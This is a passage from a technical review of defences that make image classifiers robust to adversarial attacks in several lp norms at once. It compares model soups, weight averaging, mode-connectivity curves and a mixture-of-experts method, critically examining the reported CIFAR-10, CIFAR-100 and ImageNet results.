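The training schedules and attacks were not identical, so small differences in this table mean little. The soup is about 11 points above the best network trained for a single norm and closes two thirds of that network's gap to MAX, a substantial gain for a network that never trained on two norms at once. But it is three points below the weakest of these joint methods, which differ from each other by only about two points. "Competitive" seems generous for union accuracy, though it is fair for the pairs of norms that include $l_2$.

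With 1,000 test images, each of the two main figures has a margin of error of about three points. The error in their difference should be smaller if both networks were tested on the same images, so the difference is probably real, but it could easily be four or six points.

The coarse grid may account for part of it. Only four soups on the side between the $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ networks mix the two, and union accuracy could change quickly from one to the next. In the straight-line calculation for WideResNet-70-16, moving all the weight from $\theta_\infty$ to $\theta_{\infty\to1}$ lowers $l_\infty$ accuracy by 32 points and raises $l_1$ accuracy by 62 points. With steps of 0.2, the best soup on the grid could then score up to four points below the best soup on the line. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed grid may miss better soups. In the other direction, the highest of many scores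 on the same 1,000 images is likely to be slightly too high by chance.

A finer grid probably wouldn't close the gap completely, because the soups of two networks lay below MAX and SAT for $l_\infty$ and $l_1$, the pair that determines union accuracy.

Joint training has also improved since 2023, and the comparison with MAX predates RAMP. Jiang and Singh fine-tuned an 18-layer $l_\infty$ network for 10 epochs, the same length as for the CIFAR-10 soups. RAMP reached a union accuracy of 44.6%, against 42.8% for E-AT, though its clean accuracy was 1.5 points lower. With 15 epochs, its union accuracy was 44.9%. These figures are for a smaller network and can't be compared directly with the soup's 42.0%, but a new comparison would need a stronger baseline than MAX.

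### What the choice of trade-offs costs

Soups and jointly fine-tuned networks both need a robust starting network, which is by far the largest expense. Croce and Hein timed one epoch of adversarial training for WideResNet-28-10 on a single GPU at 922 seconds for $l_\infty$, 928 for $l_2$, 949 for $l_1$, 925 for SAT and 2,479 for MAX. If we apply these times to the schedules of Croce and colleagues, the costs are roughly:

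| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Starting network, 200 epochs in $l_\infty$ | 51 hours |
| $l_2$ copy, 10 epochs | 2.6 hours |
| $l_1$ copy, 10 epochs | 2.6 hours |
| One SAT network, 10 epochs | 2.6 hours |
| One MAX network, 10 epochs | 6.9 hours |

Training the two copies takes 5.2 hours, after which every soup of the three networks is available without further training. With SAT, training for five different balances between the norms would take 13 hours, and training for all 21 points on the grid would take 54. Training a single network with MAX from random weights for 200 epochs would take about 138 hours, but this is unnecessary for anyone who already has a robust network.

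Someone who wants only one balance of robustness to the different norms has little reason to make a soup. The soup with the best union accuracy requires only the starting network and the $l_1$ copy, so it takes about as much compute as one SAT run, but SAT is likely to give better union accuracy. A soup makes more sense for someone who wants several balances or doesn't yet know which one they need.

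On ImageNet, the $l_1$ copy accounts for most of the extra compute. Training for $l_1$ uses 20 attack steps per image and training for $l_\infty$ uses two, with one more step in each case for the weight update, so an epoch of $l_1$ training takes about as much compute as seven epochs of $l_\infty$ training. Training the $l_2$ and $l_1$ copies for one epoch each takes roughly as much compute as one epoch of MAX on all three norms, and two to three times as much as one epoch of SAT. All of this is small compared with the 300 epochs of training for the starting ViT-B16.

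Choosing among the soups also takes computation. The strong attack on CIFAR-10, with 100 steps and five restarts in each of three norms, needs up to 1,500 gradient computations per image. For 1,000 images, that is up to 1.5 million, as many as the attacks use in three epochs of training. Testing all 21 soups this way could therefore take as much computation as 63 epochs, three times as much as the fine-tuning. A faster search would first attack every soup once with 40 steps per norm, which takes about as much computation as five epochs, and then use the strong attack only on the few best candidates.

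Anyone who wants to keep adjusting the balance must also store all the individual classifiers, because they can't be recovered from their average.

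## Soups that beat the specialist, and mixing weights outside zero to one

Adding some of an $l_2$ network to an $l_\infty$ network ought to cost some $l_\infty$ robustness. Croce and colleagues found that it can do the opposite. They took $\theta_\infty$ and its copy fine-tuned for $l_2$, and measured the $l_\infty$ accuracy of the soups

$$\theta(w) = w\,\theta_\infty + (1-w)\,\theta_{\infty\to2}.$$

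On both datasets, at least one soup was more robust to $l_\infty$ attacks than $\theta_\infty$, which was trained only against those attacks. The best soup on CIFAR-10 had $w = 0.9$. On ImageNet the best $w$ was above 1, so the $l_2$ copy had a negative weight. Croce and colleagues show these gains in a plot but don't report their exact size.

Soups also beat $\theta_{\infty\to2}$ against $l_2$ attacks. This is less surprising than beating $\theta_\infty$, because $\theta_{\infty\to2}$ was only briefly fine-tuned for $l_2$, while $\theta_\infty$ had a full training run.

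### What a weight above one does

Collecting terms gives

$$\theta(w) = \theta_\infty + (w-1)\,(\theta_\infty - \theta_{\infty\to2}).$$

The bracket is the difference in weights that points from the $l_2$ copy towards the original network, $\theta_\infty$. At $w = 0.9$ the soup lies a tenth of the way from $\theta_\infty$ to the copy. At $w = 1.1$ it lies the same distance from $\theta_\infty$ in the opposite direction, because a tenth of the change made by the $l_2$ fine-tuning is subtracted instead of added. A weight that is 0.50 in $\theta_\infty$ and 0.60 in the copy becomes 0.51 in the first soup and 0.49 in the second.

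Let $d = \theta_{\infty\to2} - \theta_\infty$ be the change that fine-tuning made, let $s = 1-w$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the test loss under $l_\infty$ attack at $\theta_\infty$. For small $s$,

$$\mathcal{L}_\infty(\theta_\infty + s\,d) \approx \mathcal{L}_\infty(\theta_\infty) + s\,(g \cdot d).$$

Unless the slope $g \cdot d$ is exactly zero, the loss falls on one side of $\theta_\infty$ or the other. Training gives no reason to expect a slope of zero, since it minimises the loss on the training images, under a weaker attack than the one in the test. Some soup on the line should therefore have a lower loss than the specialist, but the gain may be tiny, so its size is what matters. On this reading, the slope has opposite signs on the two datasets, so a little $l_2$ training helps against $l_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10 and hurts on ImageNet.

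*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) provides separate evidence that a specialist is not the best network for its own threat model. CIFAR-10 networks trained with an $l_\infty$ budget of 9.6/255 and tested at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 51.81%, against 50.80% for networks trained at 8/255, but their clean accuracy was lower, at 83.60% instead of 84.85%. An extrapolated soup might also gain $l_\infty$ robustness at the expense of clean accuracy or $l_2$ robustness. The plot for $w > 1$ shows only $l_\infty$ accuracy, so this remains possible.

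### Averaging along one adversarial training run

Another possible explanation is that averaging helps regardless of what the ingredients were trained for. The best evidence for this comes from averaging a single network with earlier versions of itself.

Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy eventually starts to fall on the test images while it keeps rising on the training images. In *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022), the fall began around epoch 100, in experiments that included CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The usual remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that was most robust on validation images. Rice and colleagues found in 2020 that early stopping alone could match the gains of most of the then-recent improvements to adversarial training.

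Several groups tried averaging as a remedy at about the same time, in September and October 2020. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, wanted the benefits of an ensemble without adversarially training several networks. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) collects the weights at many points of one run and averages them. Gowal's team used an exponential moving average (EMA) instead, which updates a second set of weights $\theta'$ after every training step:

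$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta.$$

The weights from $k$ steps ago have coefficient $(1-\tau)\tau^k$ in this average, so it covers roughly the last $1/(1-\tau)$ steps. Testing uses $\theta'$, while training continues from $\theta$, unaffected by the average.

The results below are for WideResNet-28-10, the architecture used for the CIFAR-10 soups, under a mixture of strong $l_\infty$ attacks. The last column gives results with 500,000 additional training images.

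| Decay rate $\tau$ | Reach in steps | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | – | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 50.46% | 58.12% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 51.37% | 58.69% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 52.10% | 59.14% |
| 0.9975 | 400 | 52.31% | 58.19% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 52.21% | 57.16% |

On CIFAR-10 alone, the best average covers about the last epoch of training and gains 1.5 points. (Gowal and colleagues report 1.41 points in their text, which matches the row for 0.999.) Ten unaveraged runs varied by only ±0.23 points, so chance does not explain the gain. Averaging also adds to the benefit of early stopping, which every network in the table used. With extra images, the gain is half as large, and averaging over too long a period does harm. The averaged network also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, which makes it easier to stop at a good time.

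Other groups found gains of similar size, but not with every training method. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined SWA with a method that trains the network on softened predictions. Across several datasets and attacks, robust accuracy rose by 0.22 to 2.03 points and clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68, but these gains can't be attributed to SWA alone. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) measures the effect of SWA separately, with three runs per method on CIFAR-10. SWA raised the AutoAttack accuracy of standard adversarial training from 51.35% to 53.98%, and that of TRADES, which penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images, from 53.16% to 54.31%. But it lowered the accuracy of MART, which treats misclassified images differently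 from the rest, from 50.95% to 48.94%.

The mixing proportions also matter. In *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023), a smaller network reached 47.94% with an EMA and 48.96% with a method that reweights the points along the training run.

### Why averaging helps, and when it doesn't

The common explanation is that averaging leads to a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. The test loss differs slightly from the training loss, so a network in a flat region should get worse by less between training and testing than one in a steep region. Chen's team argued that averaging flattens the adversarial loss and so narrows the gap between training and test robust accuracy. The evidence for such claims was thin at first. Stutz (2021) objected in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* that flatness had been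 judged only by eye for a related method, which perturbs the weights during training.

Averaging doesn't cure robust overfitting. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), the averaged network also became less robust after the learning rate dropped, as more overfitted weights entered the average. Averaging still helped when extra training data had removed the overfitting. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) therefore treats the average as an ensemble of the network at different times, and suggests that it helps most when the network stays robust from one version to the next. A simpler explanation is that averaging cancels random noise in training. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, found that networks with an EMA need less learning rate decay for this reason.

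Weight averaging can fail when a network is trained on one-step attacks. This training is fast but can end in catastrophic overfitting, where the network loses its robustness to stronger attacks. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that an ordinary exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights brought no robustness, and *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) found a limited gain and the same collapse. Late in training, almost all the weights entering the average came from a network that had lost its robustness. The second paper avoided this problem by making the EMA's decay rate depend on how well the current attacks fool the network.

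### Does averaging explain the soups?

It could explain the CIFAR-10 soup. Suppose $\theta_\infty$ and its copy each equal some ideal network plus an independent random error of the same size, and that the loss grows with the square of the error. The soup's excess loss is then

$$w^2 + (1-w)^2$$

times that of a single network. This factor is 0.82 at $w = 0.9$, so even a small share of the copy removes 18% of the excess. The copy started from $\theta_\infty$ and must share some of its error, which makes the real benefit smaller. Fine-tuning for $l_2$ also has a cost in $l_\infty$ robustness, which may be why the best soup contains so little of the copy.

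On ImageNet, the same formula gives a factor of 1.22 at $w = 1.1$, so extrapolation makes random errors larger. If the gain there is real, it has to come from the direction of the difference between the networks, not from cancelling noise.

The training recipes fit this split. Croce and colleagues used an EMA with $\tau = 0.9999$ for their ImageNet transformer, which reaches back 10,000 steps, or about 32 epochs, so there was probably little jitter left to remove. They list no averaging for CIFAR-10, where their recipe for $\theta_\infty$ was close to the one that gained 1.5 points from an EMA. Both of their CIFAR-10 ingredients were early-stopped checkpoints, but the table shows that averaging can still help such checkpoints.

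### Extra training

The soup also has an unfair advantage over $\theta_\infty$ because one of its ingredients trained for longer. On CIFAR-10, the learning rate fell smoothly during the $l_2$ copy's extra epochs, whereas the original run had cut it in two abrupt steps. This second, smoother decay might have improved the network regardless of the attack used in training. If so, a soup that gives the copy a weight of 0.1 would gain part of that improvement while avoiding most of the copy's loss of $l_\infty$ robustness from training against $l_2$ attacks.

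This is plausible for CIFAR-10, and the published results don't rule it out. It doesn't work for ImageNet, where the best soup moves away from the network that had the extra training.

### Could the gains be noise?

An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 0.5 points on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 0.7 points on the 5,000 images used for ImageNet. Picking the best of several values of $w$ also slightly favours the soup.

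The gain at $w = 0.9$ may well be smaller than these errors. Suppose accuracy along the line follows a parabola with its peak a tenth of the way to the copy. If the copy is $D$ points less robust than $\theta_\infty$, the peak is only

$$D \cdot \frac{0.1^2}{1 - 2 \times 0.1} = \frac{D}{80}$$

above $\theta_\infty$. Croce and Hein's larger network lost 18 points of $l_\infty$ accuracy when they fine-tuned it for $l_2$, which would put the gain at about 0.2 points. Real curves needn't be parabolas, and the gain could be several times larger.

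Rebuffi and colleagues report extrapolation results for the network with separate classification tokens for clean and attacked images. Moving slightly past the clean token ($\beta = 1.05$) raised clean accuracy from 83.76% to 83.81%. Moving slightly past the adversarial token ($\beta = -0.05$) raised robust accuracy from 52.19% to 52.26%. With 50,000 test images, the standard errors are 0.16 and 0.22 points. Both gains are about a third of a standard error, so it seems right that they offer the result only "for the anecdote".

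These standard errors are too large for comparing two networks on the same images, however, because the networks succeed or fail together on most images. Only the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If the soup gains $b$ images and loses $c$, the difference is $(b-c)/N$ and its standard error is roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/N$. The clean gain is a net 25 images, which would exceed two standard errors if $b+c$ were below about 156. For the robust gain, a net 35 images, the limit is about 306. Two networks that differ by a small shift in one token might have counts that low, but Rebuffi and colleagues don't report them. Even a significant paired difference would apply only to this one trained network.

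Croce and colleagues saw soups beat specialists for both pairs of norms that include $l_2$, which is the main evidence that the gains are not pure noise. A smooth curve over $w$ adds little, because neighbouring soups are nearly the same network and chance affects their results in nearly the same way. Larger extrapolations can matter elsewhere, as on Conflict Stimuli, where the best soups give the nominal network a weight of −0.4.

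### The missing control

Croce and colleagues report no control with extra $l_\infty$ training. The obvious one is to fine-tune $\theta_\infty$ for another ten epochs against $l_\infty$ attacks, on the same schedule as the $l_2$ copy, giving $\theta_{\infty\to\infty}$. This would take under three hours on one GPU by Croce and Hein's timings. The comparison with $\theta_\infty$ then has several possible outcomes:

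- If $\theta_{\infty\to\infty}$ alone gains as much as the original soup, extra training is enough to explain the result.
- If it doesn't, but a soup of $\theta_\infty$ and $\theta_{\infty\to\infty}$ does, the benefit comes from averaging.
- If only the soup with $\theta_{\infty\to2}$ gains, $l_2$ training contributes something that more $l_\infty$ training does not.
- If no gain survives on new images and in new training runs, it was noise.

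The mixing weight should be chosen using validation images, and the test should compare the networks image by image. Repeating the whole experiment from about five separately trained starting networks would show whether the gain keeps the same sign. The comparison should also include an EMA of the weights from the original run, since it needs no extra training and may provide the same gain as the soup.

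For $w > 1$, the experiment also has to measure clean accuracy and $l_2$ robustness, to show whether any improvement comes at their expense. Comparing against a step of the same length in a random direction would help check whether the $l_2$ copy matters.

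## Curved paths and mixtures of experts between robust classifiers

Soups work for copies of one robust network, but two networks from separate training runs usually have a loss barrier on the straight line between them. A curve through weight space may avoid this barrier. Since 2023, Ren Wang and co-authors have searched such curves for classifiers that resist attacks in all three norms, and their best single networks reach a union accuracy of about 42% on CIFAR-10. Unlike a soup, their method requires every attack while training the curve.

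### Bending the line

The usual choice is a quadratic Bézier curve. Its ends $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are two finished networks, which stay fixed, and its shape depends on a third set of weights $\theta$, the control point:

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The three coefficients sum to one, so every network on the curve is a soup of three ingredients. Unlike the ingredients of an ordinary soup, the control point $\theta$ doesn't have to be a good classifier itself, because training adjusts it only to make the mixtures good. The curve doesn't pass through the control point. The network halfway along the curve is $\frac14\theta_1 + \frac12\theta + \frac14\theta_2$.

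If $\theta$ is the average of the two ends, the curve is the straight line between them. Otherwise it departs from that line by

$$2t(1-t)\left(\theta - \frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right).$$

The tiny network that computes $abx$ shows how a curved path can help. The weights $(2,\, 0.5)$ and $(0.5,\, 2)$ both give $x$, but their average $(1.25,\, 1.25)$ gives $1.56x$. With the control point at $(0.75,\, 0.75)$, the middle of the curve is $(1,1)$, which gives exactly $x$, and the network a quarter of the way along gives $0.99x$. A curve doesn't always help, though. Any continuous path from $(1,1)$ to $(-1,-1)$ must take $a$ through zero, where the network outputs zero for every input. Large networks have far more directions in which a path can avoid weights that perform badly.

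To train the curve, one draws a random $t$ for each batch of images, builds the network $\phi(t)$, computes its loss and updates only the control point $\theta$. The gradient for $\theta$ is $2t(1-t)$ times the gradient for the weights of $\phi(t)$. This factor is 0.5 in the middle of the curve and about 0.1 at $t = 0.05$, so networks near the ends have little influence on $\theta$ and change little when it moves.

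A quadratic curve has only one control point, so its early and late parts can't bend independently. *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) therefore uses a cubic curve, which has two. A cubic curve might suit endpoints that resist attacks in different norms, since each half of the curve may need its own correction, but the studies of several norms below all use quadratic curves.

### Training the curve on attacks

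Even when two networks are robust, the networks on a curve between them may not be. *Exploring Diversified Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks via Robust Mode Connectivity* (Wang, Li and Liu, 2023) reports a pilot experiment with two PreResNet110 convolutional networks, one adversarially trained against $l_\infty$ attacks and the other against $l_2$ attacks, each for 150 epochs. Wang and colleagues then trained a curve between them on clean images for 50 epochs. Clean accuracy stayed high along the curve, but robust accuracy was low against both attacks, as on the curves that Zhao and colleagues had trained only on clean images.

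Wang, Li and Liu then put the attacks into the training of the curve and called the result robust mode connectivity. For a set $P$ of norms, their objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\, \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{p \in P} \max_{\delta \in \Delta_p(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f(\phi(t),\, x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

This adds up the losses in the different norms, as AVG does. The algorithm instead attacks $\phi(t)$ with MSD, which keeps the strongest of the candidate perturbations at every step, so it trains on one perturbed version of each image. In effect, this is joint training applied to a different network from the curve in each batch.

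This restored the robustness. The best network on the new curve had 48.19% accuracy against $l_\infty$ attacks and 48.63% against $l_2$ attacks. Training the curve for 100 or 150 epochs instead of 50 made accuracy vary more smoothly along it but did not improve the best point. Similar curves worked on CIFAR-100 and with WideResNet-28-10, and between networks trained against $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ attacks. Wang, Li and Liu don't report the accuracy along the straight line between the same two networks, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the bend.

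### Repeating the procedure for three norms

The group later turned this into a longer procedure for all three norms:

1. Train three networks for 50 epochs, one for each norm.
2. Train a curve between the $l_2$ and $l_1$ networks and another between the $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ networks, using the two norms of the ends for each curve.
3. Pick a network at random from near the best point of each curve, and train it for 50 epochs on the norm that its curve left out.
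4. Join the two resulting networks with a final curve, trained on all three norms, and keep the best point on it.

The method aims to search a wider region of weight space than a single training run by creating new candidates from the best points of earlier curves. A version that needs less compute replaces two of the three initial networks with copies of the $l_\infty$ network, each fine-tuned for five epochs.

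The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 for PreResNet110, with budgets of 8/255 for $l_\infty$, 1 for $l_2$ and 12 for $l_1$.

| Training | Clean | $l_\infty$ | $l_2$ | $l_1$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $l_\infty$ only | 85.00% | 49.03% | 29.66% | 16.61% | 21.85% |
| MSD, $l_\infty$ and $l_2$ | 81.61% | 48.57% | 45.92% | 35.64% | 34.37% |
| One curve, $l_\infty$ and $l_2$ | 80.90% | 48.19% | 48.63% | 38.05% | 36.3% |
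| MSD, all three norms | 81.35% | 40.14% | 48.58% | 47.50% | 38.35% |
| Repeated curves, all three norms | 81.76% | 46.21% | 51.86% | 46.23% | 41.47% |
| Repeated curves, short fine-tuning | 80.39% | 46.10% | 48.92% | 46.39% | 42.03% |

The first row contains an error. Its union accuracy (21.85%) is higher than its $l_1$ robust accuracy (16.61%), but union accuracy can't exceed any single robust accuracy. The other rows don't have this problem.

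The curve trained on $l_\infty$ and $l_2$ was also slightly better than MSD against $l_1$ attacks, which neither network had trained on. Most of that $l_1$ robustness probably comes from training on $l_2$, since MSD has it too.

For three norms, the group emphasises the lowest of the three robust accuracies, which rose from 40.14% with MSD to 46.21%. Union accuracy rose only about half as much, from 38.35% to 41.47%, because different images fail under different attacks. The version that needs less computation did just as well, with a union accuracy of 42.03%.

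The MSD baseline may also be weak. Adding $l_1$ to its training lowered its $l_\infty$ accuracy by more than eight points. Croce and Hein's 18-layer network, after MSD training on all three norms, kept 44.9% accuracy against stronger $l_\infty$ attacks. The architectures differ, so this comparison doesn't prove that the baseline is weak.

The two methods also used different amounts of training. The group counts 200 epochs for each, which is right for the repeated curves only if networks at the same stage train in parallel. In total, the repeated curves take 400 epochs, 250 on a single norm and 150 on curves. If an epoch with MSD takes twice as long as one with a single norm, as in Croce and Hein's timings, the repeated curves need about 550 units of computation, compared with 400 for MSD. The short fine-tuning saves about 90 of those 550 units.

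### Why the soups' 42.0% is not comparable

The best soup of Croce and colleagues had a union accuracy of 42.0%, almost the same as these networks, but the agreement is a coincidence. Three conditions differ:

- The $l_2$ budget was 1 for the curves and about 0.5 for the soups, so the curves faced a harder test.
- The group attacked its networks with ordinary PGD. Croce and colleagues used the stronger automatic version.
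- The soups were made of WideResNet-28-10 networks, which are much wider than PreResNet110 and probably easier to make robust.

The $l_2$ budget and the architecture favour the soups, while the attack favours the curves, so we can't tell which method is better without testing both under the same conditions.

### A cheaper path from $l_\infty$ to $l_1$

The repetition may not be necessary. In *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-ℓp Attacks*, Wang, Li and Hero (2024) trained one network against $l_\infty$ attacks for 150 epochs and fine-tuned a copy against $l_1$ attacks for ten. They then joined the two networks with a single curve, trained for 50 epochs on both kinds of attack. They call the method efficient robust mode connectivity (ERMC). It took about 36% less time than the same procedure with both end networks fully trained.

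They justify leaving out $l_2$ with the convex hull argument from E-AT. At their budgets, that argument doesn't guarantee robustness even for an affine classifier, because the largest $l_2$ ball in the hull has a radius of about 0.61 and they tested with a budget of 1. Still, the omission did no visible harm. The best network on the curve had 48.76% accuracy against $l_2$ PGD attacks, compared with 48.58% for MSD, which trains on them.

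ERMC also builds an ensemble by averaging the outputs of several evenly spaced networks from a stretch of the curve where accuracy exceeds 37% against $l_\infty$ attacks and 43% against $l_1$ attacks.

| Network | Clean | Union (PGD) | $l_\infty$ (AutoAttack) | $l_2$ (AutoAttack) | $l_1$ (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 81.35% | 38.35% | 37.87% | 45.9% | 45.27% |
| E-AT | 79.3% | 41.08% | 41.41% | 46.5% | 47.82% |
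| ERMC, one network | 82.66% | 41.94% | 44.88% | 45.88% | 43.97% |
| ERMC, three networks | 79.61% | 45.27% | 42.88% | 44.57% | 47.37% |
| ERMC, five networks | 79.41% | 51.41% | 49.33% | 50.55% | 52.41% |

A single network from this one curve has a union accuracy of 41.94%, about the same as the 41.47% and 42.03% from the repeated curves, and took 210 epochs instead of 400. The comparison is fair because the architecture, the budgets, the kind of attack and even the MSD figures are the same. The repeated curves improved $l_2$ accuracy by three points, but the extra rounds seem to have had no other benefit.

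The single network's union accuracy is less than a point higher than that of E-AT, which needs no curve. It is 3.4 points more accurate on clean images and 3.5 points more robust to $l_\infty$ under AutoAttack, but 3.9 points less robust to $l_1$. This looks more like a different balance of the usual trade-off than a clear improvement, although the higher clean accuracy is an advantage.

The reported union accuracies of the ensembles are too high, because union accuracy can't exceed the accuracy in any single norm. Under AutoAttack, the ensemble of three classifies only 42.88% of images correctly in $l_\infty$, so its union accuracy can't be 45.27%. The ensemble of five can reach at most 49.33%, not the reported 51.41%. Under a strong enough attack, the ensemble of three is less robust than the single network in both $l_\infty$ and $l_2$. The ensemble of five does better in every norm, but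 takes five times the computation per image. The six-point gain from three networks to five is surprisingly large for neighbouring networks on one curve, and would be worth checking with attacks designed for ensembles.

### Experts taken from the path

In an ensemble, every network votes on every image, including networks that are weak against the attack. *Robust CurveMoE*, by Xu Zhang and Ren Wang, instead tries to choose the right network for each image. It is a mixture of experts, a network in which some layers have several versions (the experts) and a small component called a router selects which version processes the input.

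Zhang and Wang train a curve between an $l_1$ network and an $l_\infty$ network, this time on all three norms. Networks near each end resist that end's norm best, while $l_2$ robustness peaks in between. Before choosing experts, they discard the networks that are too vulnerable in any one norm. If $A_p(t)$ is the validation accuracy of $\phi(t)$ under attack in norm $p$, they keep the points with

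$$\min_p A_p(t) \;\ge\; \max_{t'} \min_p A_p(t') - \tau,$$

where the tolerance $\tau$ is two percentage points. From these they select four: the best on clean images and the best in each norm.

Copying the whole network four times would take a lot of memory, so only three layers get four experts each. Zhang and Wang choose the layers to which the loss under attack is most sensitive, as measured by its gradient. The other layers come from one network on the curve, picked because its weights are close to those of all four specialists. Each of the three layers has its own router, which scores the four experts and uses only the highest-scoring one, so an image can take any of $4^3 = 64$ routes through the network. Since the combined network was not on the curve, Zhang and Wang fine-tune the experts and routers on a mixture of clean images and MSD attacks in all three norms.

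They also save time by updating only 30% of the control point's weights, those with the largest squared gradients at the start. They prove that, for a smooth loss, freezing the rest raises the best achievable loss by at most

$$\frac{L}{2}\,\|\Delta_{\text{frozen}}\|_2^2,$$

where $L$ measures how fast the gradient can change and $\Delta_{\text{frozen}}$ is the distance the frozen weights would have moved in full training. Nobody knows that distance in advance, and using the initial gradient to predict it is a heuristic. It worked well in their tests, cutting the time to train the curve by 36% with less than a point of lost accuracy. Updating half the weights saved almost as much, 35%.

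On CIFAR-100 with WideResNet-28-10, at the usual budgets, the mixture had a union accuracy of 18.23%, compared with 15.86% for ERMC and 15.21% for MSD. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 58.34%, compared with 55.65% for ERMC and 54.72% for MSD. On ImageNet-100 with a small vision transformer, the mixture had a union accuracy of 39.65% and ERMC 37.52%. Using five expert layers instead of three raised the mixture's union accuracy to 19.45% on CIFAR-100 and 42.93% on ImageNet-100, but seven layers lowered it slightly.

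### Attacking the router

The router gives an attacker a new target. An $l_\infty$ attacker could change an image so that the router sends it to the $l_1$ expert, which is weaker against $l_\infty$ attacks, and then fool that expert. The main results come from AutoAttack, run separately in each norm and without a loss term aimed at the router. AutoAttack relies largely on gradients, which describe the effect of small changes and may miss the sudden switch from one expert to another.

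Zhang and Wang did test an attack of this kind. It maximises a sum of two terms, one for the error of the $l_1$ expert and the other (with weight 0.8) for the router's preference for that expert. They ran it on mixtures built with different tolerances $\tau$:

| Dataset | $\tau$ | Clean | $l_\infty$, AutoAttack | $l_\infty$, aimed at the router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 58.34% | 19.71% | 14.58% |
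| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 61.28% | 21.45% | 9.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 62.73% | 22.29% | 9.74% |
| ImageNet-100 | 2 | 73.58% | 41.96% | 38.18% |
| ImageNet-100 | 5 | 73.86% | 42.85% | 31.79% |
| ImageNet-100 | 10 | 73.84% | 47.53% | 15.67% |

A looser tolerance makes the network look more robust under AutoAttack but makes it much weaker against the targeted attack. In the last row, the two figures differ by 32 points. Zhang and Wang reasonably take this as support for the strict tolerance, but it also undermines their main results.

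Zhang and Wang don't say whether the targeted attack had the usual budget, or whether the last column gives the accuracy of the whole network. If both are true, the union accuracy on CIFAR-100 is at most 14.58%, not 18.23%. The mixture is then no better than either baseline, whose accuracies don't change because they have no router to attack. On ImageNet-100 the limit is 38.18%, so the lead over ERMC is at most 0.7 points. Zhang and Wang did not try $l_1$ or $l_2$ attacks that steer images to the wrong expert, which could lower both limits further.

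### What a path gives up

A defender who later also wants protection against small rotations can add one more fine-tuned copy to a soup. With a curve, they have to retrain the control point on all the attacks together, and with a mixture of experts, they have to fine-tune the experts and routers again.

A trained curve keeps some of the soup's flexibility, since each value of $t$ gives a different balance between the norms. It offers less choice than a soup of three networks, which has two proportions to adjust instead of one. Curves also remain an option for separately trained robust networks that don't average well.

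For copies of one network, the case for a curve is weaker. The two ends in ERMC are $\theta_\infty$ and $\theta_{\infty\to1}$, which has had ten epochs of fine-tuning. Croce and colleagues averaged the same kind of pair along a straight line on CIFAR-10 without collapse. ERMC adds 50 epochs of joint training, and the jointly trained weights make up half of the network in the middle of the curve. The results may therefore come mostly from joint training and hardly at all from the curve's shape. Wang, Li and Hero could have checked this by testing the straight line between their two ends and by fine-tuning $\theta_\infty$ itself on both norms for the same 50 epochs, but they report neither test.

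## What a soup offers against attacks not known in advance

Croce and colleagues write that changing the mixing weights lets their soups "quickly adapt to new unseen attacks." The published experiments support this claim much better for some possible meanings of "unseen" than for others.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

A defence might do without advance knowledge of every attack in any of these senses:

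- No joint training: no training run uses all the attacks together, but each attack has an ingredient trained on it.
- Adaptation: a new attack appears, and the defender then changes the mixing weights or adds an ingredient fine-tuned for it.
- Unforeseen robustness: the network resists an attack that influenced neither the training of any ingredient nor the choice of mixing weights.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) defines precisely which attacks count as known in advance. A defender's knowledge set contains every attack that the defender uses information about when choosing a model. The defender has full knowledge if this set equals the set of attacks in the test, partial knowledge if the two sets differ but overlap, and no knowledge if they share no attacks.

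Choosing mixing weights by their accuracy under $l_1$ attacks is a form of model selection, so it puts $l_1$ in the knowledge set even if no ingredient was trained on it. By this definition, a soup for three known norms is a full-knowledge defence, like a network trained with MAX.

### What the soup experiments cover

The experiments clearly show robustness without joint training, because each training run for the CIFAR-10 soups used only one norm.

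The results also give good support for adapting a soup to a new attack, at least one in another $l_p$ norm. Each copy's fine-tuning depends only on the starting network, so a copy made a year later would be no different from one made with the rest. The new copy needs only a short fine-tuning, and the existing copies need no retraining.

Changing only the mixing weights requires no training, but it can draw only on robustness that the ingredients already have. If every ingredient fails against a new attack, there is little reason to expect a mixture of them to resist it. Croce and colleagues propose adding ingredients as new attacks appear, but all the ingredients they used were nominal or robust in an $l_p$ norm. A copy fine-tuned for, say, warped images might not average as well with the others.

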